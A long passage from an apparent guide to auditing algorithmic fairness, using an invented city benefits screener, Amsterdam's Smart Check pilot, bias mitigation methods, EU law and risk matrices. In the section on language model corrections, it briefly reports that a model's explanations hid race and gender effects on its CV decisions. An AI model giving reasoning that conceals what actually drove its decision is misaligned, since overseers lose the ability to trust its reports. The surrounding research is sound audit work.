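Being selected in hiring is good for a person, whereas being flagged is bad, so the city has to decide whether to compare the shares of each group that were flagged or the shares that were not. The choice determines whether the screener passes on the same data. If the city compares the shares left unflagged, the ratio is 80 percent divided by 90 percent, or 0.89, and the screener passes. If it compares the shares flagged, the ratio is 10 percent divided by 20 percent, or 0.5, and the screener fails badly.

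When a bad outcome is rare, most people in every group escape it, so the ratio of escape rates stays close to 1 even if one group suffers the outcome far more often. If the screener flagged 1 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, the ratio of unflagged rates would be 80 ÷ 99, or 0.81, and the screener would still pass despite flagging group B twenty times as often. For a burden that falls on a minority of people, the ratio of flag rates is more informative, and a provider who reports only the ratio of unflagged rates should have to explain why.

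The guidelines are less mechanical than the way people use them, and the four-fifths figure is meant only to show when to investigate further. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Flag rates of 10 and 20 percent would be significant in both senses, because chance would almost never produce them with thousands of applications in each group, and weeks without money matter in practice. Even when the ratio is bad, the employer can defend a selection test by showing that it is valid for the job, but should choose the test with less adverse impact when two are about equally valid.

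Its official standing is now in doubt. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, though no final rule had appeared when the article came out. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Other agencies could go on applying the guidelines, and the rule of thumb may well stay in use in computing papers even if the guidelines are withdrawn, since authors there use it for systems unrelated to employment.

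### What the records leave out

All of these measures except demographic parity compare the model's flags with the truth about each claim. An assessor seldom knows the truth and has to rely on a record, which may contain the bias that the measure should detect.

COMPAS's developer defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, this definition misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Comparing COMPAS with another tool would not reveal the problem if the other tool also relied on arrests. Chouldechova concedes the same problem, citing FBI figures that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, a fairness test based on their records may be misleading even if the calculations are correct.

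The clearest evidence comes from the health-care algorithm that used expected cost as a proxy for need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for a programme of extra care. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

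Yet the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. An auditor who checked its calibration against cost would have found nothing wrong, but using the same formula to check it against illness would have revealed a large bias. The choice of formula mattered less here than what the score was compared with. Obermeyer and colleagues knew that no algorithm could satisfy every definition of fairness, so they started from the programme's purpose, which was to direct help to patients with complex health needs. They then asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill.

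Later researchers have tried to detect such problems with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method called AEquity on a similar case. The test used data from 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as outcomes to predict. A method like this can help an assessor choose an outcome, but only from those already recorded.

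The benefits screener learned from past investigations, which raises the same question. Suppose wrong claims were equally common in both groups, at 10 percent, and that before the city had a model, it investigated a random 10 percent of applications from group A and 20 percent from group B. It would have found 80 wrong claims in group A and 40 in group B. If the provider then treated every uninvestigated claim as correct, the training data would show wrong claims in 1 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B. The model would learn that group B was twice as risky, even though the groups differed only in how often the city had investigated them.

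In the actual example, wrong claims are twice as common in group B, but the city cannot know this until it checks some unflagged claims. Its files contain the flag rates and the precision, but not the true or false positive rates. A city that reports only the figures in its files will therefore report equal precision and omit the false positive rates, which make the screener look worst.

If investigators checked a random sample of 400 unflagged claims from each group, without stopping anyone's payment, they could expect to find about 22 wrong claims in group A and 50 in group B. That is enough to roughly estimate how many wrong claims the model misses, which they could then use to estimate both error rates.

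A claim can be wrong because the applicant lied, because the form was confusing, or because an official typed in the wrong figure, so even a perfect count of wrong claims would not measure wrongdoing. If more people in group B read the form in a second language, the city may be responsible for part of the group's higher base rate. The usual defence of the screener is that it flags group B more often because group B has more wrong claims. That would still be true, but it would be a weak defence if the city caused some of the errors. The city should sort the wrong claims it finds by cause before it relies on that argument.

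### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations never record the group membership that these comparisons need, some for good privacy reasons. Jacobs and Wallach prefer that people report their own race or gender, and warn that inferring it from other data is likely to do harm even when the analyst means well. These categories are contested, differ between cultures and change over time, so a guess can be wrong in more than one way.

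Guessing people's group membership can also hide a disparity. Suppose the city infers membership from addresses and wrongly places 10 percent of group A in group B and 20 percent of group B in group A. If these mistakes are unrelated to who gets flagged, the apparent flag rates become 10.5 percent for group A and 16.7 percent for group B. The measured ratio is then about 1.6 instead of the true 2, and no one could tell from the figures. If the mistakes are related to the flags, for instance because the model also uses addresses, the measured disparity could be either too large or too small.

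The EEOC guidelines said that employers should keep records of their selection procedures' effects by race, sex and ethnic group, with safeguards against misuse. Large employers could keep them for a sample. If an employer kept no such records and employed unusually few people from some group, the agencies could infer adverse impact, which removed the advantage of not collecting the data. A city could adapt the idea by asking a random sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily and storing the answers where caseworkers cannot see them. People who distrust the city may decline to answer, so it should publish the response rate with the results.

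### Bias in language models

A language model can show bias in what it writes as well as in what it decides, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure this. Some, such as the HONEST score, count offensive completions of a sentence. Others give the model a description of two people and a question the text doesn't answer, such as which of them is bad at mathematics, and count how often the model picks the answer that fits a stereotype.

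Such a score may not predict how the model would treat job applicants. If so, it lacks what Jacobs and Wallach call predictive validity, meaning that a measure should predict other things related to the concept. A model can learn to answer "cannot tell" whenever a question looks like a test of prejudice, but a model that ranks applicants has to put somebody first. It may also consistently mark one group down slightly without ever writing an offensive word. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about hiring until someone has compared the same model's score with how it treats applicants.

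It makes more sense to test the task itself. The assessor gives the model the same application twice, changing only the name or some other sign of the applicant's group, and compares the results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* applied this method to applications for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and gender. Suppose the invented city wants a language model to shortlist new caseworkers, and tests it on two versions of each of 1,000 applications, one with a name typical of group A and one with a name typical of group B. The model shortlists 200 of the group A versions and 180 of the group B versions. The ratio of 0.9 satisfies the four-fifths rule. But each pair of applications differs only in the name, so if the gap persists when the city repeats the test, the names must be causing it, and some applicants would lose interviews because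 of them.

Paired tests also avoid the conflict between measures. Both sets of applicants have the same qualifications, so their base rates are equal, which is one of the two exceptions Kleinberg and colleagues identified. But paired tests would miss a preference for a qualification that few people in group B have had the chance to get. They also cover only the instructions the assessor tried, so the city should use the real job description and the real limit on the number of interviews.

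When a model's output is free text, such as a summary of each applicant, it has to be graded, increasingly by another language model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these automated judges. Grading each summary ten times and averaging the grades removes much of the random error, but not the systematic error. If the judge gives higher grades to the way people in group A write, all ten grades will be skewed in the same direction, and averaging them will make the result look more trustworthy without removing this bias.

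### Defending one choice

An assessor who cannot satisfy every measure has to say why one deserves priority. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss an argument from Rawls for bank loans, which gives priority to the error that harms the worst-off group most. The same argument can lead to a different measure elsewhere. For a medical diagnosis, that error may be a missed illness, because the patient goes without treatment. In hiring, the assessor should ask whether an applicant's background affects the chance of getting the job, because Rawls puts fair equality of opportunity ahead of the welfare of the worst-off. This requires a causal measure rather than a comparison of error rates.

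For applicants, the screener's most harmful error is flagging a correct claim, which suggests measuring bias by the false positive rate. Chouldechova shows how to convert a gap in this rate into a gap in harm by multiplying it by the difference the decision makes. If a flag delays payment by four weeks, people with correct claims wait an average of 3.5 extra days in group B and about 1.6 in group A. The average is artificial, since most people wait no extra time and a few wait four weeks, but it expresses the measure in a unit applicants would recognise.

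When precision and true positive rates are equal across groups, the gap in false positive rates follows from the different base rates, so the city could reasonably object that it treats the same evidence in the same way. This explains the gap but doesn't make it acceptable. An applicant in group B who filled in the form correctly has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of being wrongly flagged because other people in the group made mistakes. Anyone who thinks fairness means giving equal weight to equal evidence will still prefer precision as the measure, and no further calculation will settle that disagreement. The city can at least ask its applicants, in plain words, who should bear the consequences of mistakes.

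The city has good reason to make the false positive rate its main measure and keep precision as a check. If precision fell to 30 percent in group B and stayed at 50 percent in group A, the city would be stopping people's money on weaker evidence because of their group. The city should also report the counts used to calculate the rates, because delaying 500 more correct claims in group A would close the gap without helping anyone. That would not be fairer under Rawls's principle, which concerns how well off the worst-off people are.

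### Critics of statistical fairness

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for the right percentage at all. Jacobs and Wallach observe that parity measures appeal to computer scientists partly because the measures consider only a single system and ignore the society around it. They doubt that such measures could capture more than one or two of the four ideas of equal opportunity that the philosopher Richard Arneson distinguishes. A measure that leaves out justice is also unlikely to help correct a historical wrong.

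Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness as an alternative to comparing groups. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly. This protects people whose treatment a group average would hide, such as an applicant in group A whom the model flags even though it doesn't flag a nearly identical applicant. But somebody has to define "similar" and decide, for example, whether two applicants with the same income are alike if one has savings and the other has three children. Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best approximation that society agrees on, and Jacobs and Wallach replied that this hides most of the difficulty.

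Others would look at the procedure. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that an employer who filled jobs by lottery would achieve demographic parity, but that few people would call this fair, because applicants expect an employer to judge them on merit. In the screener's case, equal error rates would not satisfy a procedural critic if applicants could not see the evidence against them and answer it before the money stopped.

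The most radical proposal is to stop adjusting the model and change the process around it. The city could simplify the form, correct its own data entry, or keep paying people while it investigates. Continuing payments would not change any figure in the table of four measures. The false positive rates would still be 5.6 and 12.5 percent, and group B would still attract more suspicion. But a flag on a correct claim would no longer leave anyone short of the rent, which adjusting the rates alone could not guarantee.

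These critics are right that a city can pass a fairness test and still run an unjust system, but it doesn't follow that the city should abandon the tests. Chouldechova cites a large literature showing that statistical tools are generally more accurate than professional judgement, as well as studies of whether human decisions are racially biased. A caseworker who selects files by instinct also produces false positives, and the city can't know how the rates differ between groups unless it counts them by group.

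## Testing whether bias mitigation worked

The benefits screener wrongly flags 12.5 percent of correct claims in group B and 5.6 percent in group A. If the city decides this gap is unjustified, it can try bias mitigation, which means changing the data, the model, the decision rule or how it uses the output to reduce bias. Most methods can shrink the gap they target, at least on test data. An assessor also has to find out who is worse off as a result and whether the improvement lasts once the city uses the system on real applicants.

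### Four places to make a correction

The provider can correct the data by reweighting it, so that some past cases count more than others in training. It first calculates how many wrong claims each group would have if wrong claims were equally common in both groups. In the screener's figures, 12 percent of all claims are wrong, so group B would have 240 wrong claims instead of 400. The provider then divides the expected number by the actual number to get a weight, and trains the model using these weights.

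| Past cases | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, wrong claim | 800 | 960 | 1.20 |
| Group A, correct claim | 7,200 | 7,040 | 0.98 |
| Group B, wrong claim | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |
| Group B, correct claim | 1,600 | 1,760 | 1.10 |

In the weighted data, wrong claims are equally common in both groups. This is a sensible repair if the original difference arose because investigators used to check group B more often. If the difference was real, the provider has trained the model on data that misrepresents the applicants.

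Training software normally searches for the model with the fewest errors. To correct bias during training, the provider can add a penalty to the error count, equal to the gap between the groups multiplied by a number λ (lambda), and have the software search for the lowest total. If λ is zero, nothing changes. As λ grows, the gap shrinks towards zero, usually with some loss of accuracy. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analyse a version for a bank that weighs its profit against unequal lending rates.

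The city can change the decision threshold without the provider's help. It takes past applications with known outcomes, calculates group B's false positive rate at each possible risk score, and picks the score at which the rate matches group A's. It then flags group B applications only above that score, so it has to know each applicant's group when it decides.

Finally, the city can keep the model's flags as they are and change how employees handle them. *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes such a procedure for Smart Check, a welfare model that Amsterdam tested in 2023. One employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much. This approach needs no data on group membership at the time of the decision, but it works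 only if employees are willing to overrule the model. An assessor can count how often they do so for each group.

### A stricter threshold for group B

Suppose the city raises the threshold for group B until the false positive rates match. Wrongful flags in the group fall from 200 to about 89. The higher threshold also misses some wrong claims, so correct flags fall from 200 to 120.

| | Group B before | Group B after | Group A |
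|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims flagged | 200 | 89 | 400 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 200 | 120 | 400 |
| Share of applications flagged | 20% | 10.4% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| True positive rate | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Precision | 50% | 57% | 50% |

The true positive rate is now 120 ÷ 400, or 30 percent, and precision is 120 ÷ 209, or 57 percent. The groups now have equal false positive rates and nearly equal flag rates, but their true positive rates and precision, which were equal before, now differ. A provider who advertised the improvements and a critic who complained about the new disparities would both be telling the truth.

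The effect is easier to judge from the number of people affected than from the percentages. Each year, the city no longer flags 111 correct applications and 80 wrong ones from group B, so 111 more people get their money on time and 80 more wrong claims are missed. That may well be a good exchange, but 42 percent of these 191 applications are wrong. The city still flags applications from group A with the same risk scores, and an applicant in that group could reasonably ask why the two groups are treated differently.

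The result also depends on what the city does with the spare investigators. If it requires 1,200 investigations a year, it will have to flag another 191 applications. Most would probably come from group A, and many of the flags would be correct.

### Levelling down

Bias mitigation can equalise error rates between groups by making the better-off group worse off, without helping the other group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Their example is an imaginary system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developer first makes the system more cautious about Black patients, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. Once further improvement would reduce accuracy too much, the developer can still narrow the gap by relabelling some high-risk white patients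 as low-risk. More white patients then go undiagnosed, with no benefit to Black patients.

This can happen without any developer intending it. A rule that two rates must be equal doesn't specify what the rate should be, and developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. The way to equalize the rates with the least loss of accuracy is to change the decisions the model is least sure about, in both groups. One group's rate rises and the other's falls until they meet in between. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples, including one of reweighting, from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Some of IBM's code samples did not even improve fairness on the data used to train the model.

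Developers often report only the gap between groups, which hides the losses. For the screener, the gap could be zero in any of the last three rows below.

| False positive rates | Correct claims delayed, group A | Correct claims delayed, group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% and 12.5% (now) | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 5.6% in both | 400 | 89 | 489 |
| 8% in both | 576 | 128 | 704 |
| 12.5% in both | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |

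Equalizing the false positive rates at 8 percent would help 72 people in group B but delay payment to 176 more in group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. For the screener, this could be a false positive rate of no more than 6 percent in any group. The city could meet that standard only by lowering group B's rate, and raising group A's would not help.

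### Harm that comes later

A correction can also hurt the group it is supposed to help. Liu and colleagues modelled a bank that lends to two groups with different credit scores. A borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150, so a loan raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. At 60 percent, the expected change is 0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150, a loss of 15 points.

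If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank would normally lend only to people with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. On average, those loans help the borrowers too. But a rule that the bank must lend to the same share of both groups makes it accept applicants with lower scores from the poorer-scoring group, some of whom may have less than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

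In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, whereas equal true positive rates did not. When a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a good loan, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule did harm. They also showed that equal true positive rates can do worse than equal lending rates in other conditions, so an assessor can't assume that equal true positive rates are always safer.

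The model assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, so it may understate the harm of refusing loans. If inaccurate scores lead a bank to underestimate one group's ability to repay, lending more to that group is more likely to help its members.

The stricter threshold for group B could also cause delayed harm. Some of the 80 extra wrong claims that the city misses will be honest mistakes. If the city finds them a year later and demands the money back, people it meant to spare an investigation will be in debt instead. An assessor who counted only wrongful flags would miss this harm and record the change as a success.

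Liu and colleagues' approach requires knowing in advance how a decision changes people's lives. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a training method that uses observed later outcomes instead. The city could use such a method only if it recorded what happened to applicants after the decision, including debts and rent arrears.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more care than most cities but still failed to show that its bias correction had worked. It began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a scandal broke over a national childcare benefits algorithm. The state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The fullest account of the Amsterdam project is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the text of an article from a joint investigation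 by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications need investigation. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The city's safeguards were extensive. It chose a type of model whose predictions staff could trace, and gave the model 15 variables, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city assessed the effects on data protection and human rights, and consulted privacy officials, the firm Deloitte, and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it still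 asked the city to stop, because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and it thought the intrusion disproportionate.

The city chose to measure bias by the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. For the invented screener, this share would be 5 percent in group A and 10 percent in group B.

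Amsterdam then tested the model on about eleven months of real applications. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western ones. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they erred in the opposite direction.

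The data scientists reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, much as in the table of weights above. The gap between the two groups nearly vanished on the test data. But the city had not checked whether the model had become worse for full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Lighthouse Reports found that it had.

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a pilot.

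| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation.

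The excess of flags has a simple explanation. More than half of the 3,400 past cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. The model therefore greatly overestimated how many cases merited investigation, and its threshold of 0.56 was too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

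The gap may be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. A 22 percent gap would then mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear about 15 percent of the time. The actual counts may have given stronger evidence, but a pilot of this size cannot reliably detect moderate differences, especially in small groups.

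The accounts also conflict. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city says that the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The article republished by the Pulitzer Center reports that a person also reviewed each application in the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the manual process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had given up its best way to test whether the bias mitigation worked.

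In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project manager had wanted another twelve months of testing. The city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping was reasonable, since the model had failed on efficiency too. But Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has also repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who opposed the project, had warned that correcting for nationality could leave other groups exposed, such as migrant women in particular postcodes. The same objection applies to caseworkers, though people can at least ask a caseworker for reasons.

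### Corrections that fail in language models

The simplest correction for a language model is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with pairs of CVs that differed in signs of race or gender. In a simple test, four different anti-bias instructions brought the gap between groups close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and culture, or an order to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

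An assessor has to compare the models' decisions, because their explanations did not reveal the bias. In one set of tests, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a correction inside the model. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for texts about each of two groups. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave a direction that represents race or gender. When the model read a new CV, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, so that the model could no longer easily tell them apart. The gaps between groups fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending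 on the model.

This is promising, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a city that rents a commercial model won't have. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions and covered only two races and two genders. Newer models may behave differently, so the city would have to repeat the test on the one it uses.

Reducing one bias can increase another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four mitigation methods, including instructions, changes to activations and edits to the model itself, on ten fairly small models. Each time, they targeted one kind of bias, such as gender, and measured bias across race, gender, religion and profession. Mitigation sometimes reduced the targeted bias, but it often worsened the others or made the model less coherent.

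The StereoSet benchmark combines two scores. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score (LMS) is the percentage in which it rates a sensible sentence as more likely than an irrelevant one. The combined score is LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) ÷ 50. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 gets 72. If mitigation brings its SS to 50 but lowers its LMS to 70, the combined score falls to 70. StereoSet scores, like other benchmark scores, are weak evidence of how a model would treat applicants.

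A city might instead have a language model write the code for a screener. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found that forbidding the model to use certain attributes did not reduce bias evenly. Giving it worked examples of sound reasoning helped more. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for biases that nobody thought to list, and tests it on hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. The search limits the risk of false alarms from running many tests, a risk that grows with every group an assessor adds.

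### Legal limits and European standards

A separate threshold for group B may be illegal even if it works. If the groups differ by ethnic origin, a group A applicant could claim direct discrimination if the city flagged them at a score that would not get a group B applicant flagged. EU law allows very few justifications for direct discrimination. It does allow "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages, but a court might not accept that a lower risk of investigation qualifies. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Reweighting is easier to defend because it does not use a person's group when making a decision, but it could still be unlawful.

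Data protection law restricts testing for bias as well as correcting it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits most uses of data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to deployers, so the city should check the Act as amended in 2026 before it collects any data.

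A court may also reject the whole system, however small the gap between groups. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a 2020 ruling in which a court in The Hague found SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, unlawful because of its effect on private life.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias that could lead to discrimination and to take appropriate measures against it, but it sets no metric or threshold. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. Delays to the standards supporting the Act were one reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. An international technical specification from 2024, ISO/IEC TS 12791, already covers ways to treat bias in models that classify or predict.

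### A protocol for the assessor

Before seeing any results, the city should write down its main measure, the groups it will check, the number of investigations per year and the date of the decision, because with four measures and a dozen groups, at least one result will nearly always have improved. The groups should include some that the correction does not target, such as parents, and some combinations, such as women in group B.

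The old model should keep running in the background on the same applications as the new one, for comparison. Investigators can then check the roughly 191 applications a year that only the old threshold would have flagged, without stopping anyone's payment, to see which applicants the correction rightly spared and which real problems it missed. Caseworkers should also judge a random sample without seeing the model's result. Comparing the results with last year's figures is much weaker evidence, because the applicants or the rules may have changed.

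In three months the city would see about 400 correct claims from group B. If the true false positive rate were 5.6 percent, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 3.4 to 7.8 percent. After a year the range narrows to about 4.5 to 6.7 percent. Debts and rent arrears take longer to appear, so the city should follow a sample of applicants for a second year. It should also test again whenever it changes the model, the form or the rules. *Applied and Filtered* audited a public employment service using five years of real decisions, and looked for disparities at each recruitment stage and over time.

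The city could adopt these limits for the first year and treat the correction as a failure if the screener exceeds any of them.

| Result | Expected | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, group B | 5.6% | 7% |
| False positive rate, group A | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Wrong claims missed in group B | 280 | 350 |
| False positive rate in any other group | As with the old model | A rise larger than chance would explain |

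The limits allow for some random variation, including in the third row, where the city has to estimate the number from a random sample of 400 unflagged claims. The second row would detect levelling down, and the last would detect what happened to parents in Amsterdam.

The city also has to decide in advance what to do if the result is unclear. Amsterdam treated doubt as a reason to stop, which protects applicants from an unproven model but leaves them subject to whatever replaces it. If caseworkers replace the model, the city should hold their decisions to the same limits.

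## Combining the results and reaching a decision

The city now has separate results for the screener's transparency, accountability, effects on rights and bias, and it has to decide whether to keep using the system. If it adds up the scores, the total can depend on how the assessor happened to number the levels, even if every score is correct.

### Why the labels can pick the winner

Suppose assessors rate two systems on three principles, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

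| | Accountability | Rights | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| System Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

X wins by a point. But on an ordinal scale, the numbers 1 to 5 only show the order of the five levels, so the assessors could just as well have numbered them 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10. With those numbers, the same ratings give X 10 + 1 + 9 = 20 and Y 8 + 8 + 8 = 24, so Y wins.

Y wins whenever the rise from the lowest level to the middle one is worth more than the rises from the middle to the fourth level and from the middle to the fifth combined. With the original labels, the first rise is worth 2 points and the other two total 3. With the new labels, the first is worth 7 and the other two still total 3. Choosing the labels therefore means deciding how much accountability and fairness people should give up to lift a system's respect for rights from very poor to middling.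 An assessor who uses 1 to 5 out of habit makes that ethical decision without noticing.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists several sets of numbers for the same five ranks, including 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With that set, X would score higher, by 25 to 12. Krisper remarks that nobody would multiply "high" by "moderate", but people readily multiply the numbers that replace those words.

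If one system is at least as good as another on every principle and better on at least one, it has the higher total whatever numbers label the levels. Neither X nor Y meets this condition, and often neither of two serious candidates for the same job will.

### What weights assume

Weights set how much of one principle makes up for a loss in another. If the assessors return to the labels 1 to 5 and count rights twice, X gets 11 and Y gets 12. They are then treating one level of rights as worth two levels of accountability, at the bottom of the scale as well as the top. People who choose weights should ask how much of one principle they would give up for a little more of the other, instead of asking which matters more, as they usually do. The question of how much to give up is harder to answer, and the answer may differ at each level.

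Some researchers try to derive the weights from data. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, a 2025 paper on military simulations, bases them on how much a system's performance on each attribute varies between scenarios, and one version also uses human judgement. This suits the paper's purpose of steering a search towards high-risk situations, but variation would be a poor guide to an attribute's importance. If every version of the screener humiliated applicants equally, the dignity score would not vary, and a rule that gave more weight to more variable attributes would give dignity no weight.

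*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) calls averaging across characteristics "troublesome" because it ignores what users care about, and proposes sampling preferences instead. We can apply this idea to X and Y by treating every possible set of weights as equally likely. X wins for two thirds of the sets if the scale is labelled 1 to 5, but Y wins for 68 percent if it is labelled 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10. Sampling usefully shows how much the result depends on the weights, but the result still depends on the labels, because the steps of the scale have no agreed size.

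A total also hides the individual scores, so someone who sees only 10 and 9 cannot tell that X has the worst possible score on rights. Some other formulas penalize a very low score more. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, gives X 2.7 and Y 3, although multiplying ordinal scores is no more justified than adding them.

The formula for combining scores can change whether a system passes, even when it has little effect on rankings. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting language models on moral reasoning and safety, tried four formulas. The top three strategies were the same each time, and no strategy moved by more than one place. But one strategy with unbalanced scores got 0.224 with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight, and 0.392 with an ordinary average. With a pass mark of 0.3, it would fail under the first formula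 and pass under the second. This matters to the city because it needs a yes-or-no decision on one system, not a ranking of several.

### Risk matrices

Many assessors combine ratings in a risk matrix, a grid that turns a level of likelihood and a level of severity into a level of risk. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that this method has much the same problems as adding ratings, even though the assessor never writes down a sum. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size, as the city found when its plan to cut delayed claims from 600 to 60 left the rating at "high". It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

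Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues that rates two fuel leaks using a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both happen often enough to get the highest frequency rating. The standard rates the small leak's severity as negligible, so its risk is medium, while the large leak's risk is high. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

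Cox shows that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and the matrix divides both into low and high at 0.5. A hazard at 0.375 on both gets the lowest rating, while one with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 gets a medium rating because its frequency is high. Multiplying frequency by severity gives a risk of 0.14 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. It does the same for every pair in which it rates one hazard low and the other medium. Harms from a system like the screener may well follow this pattern, since waiting is common and losing a flat is rare.

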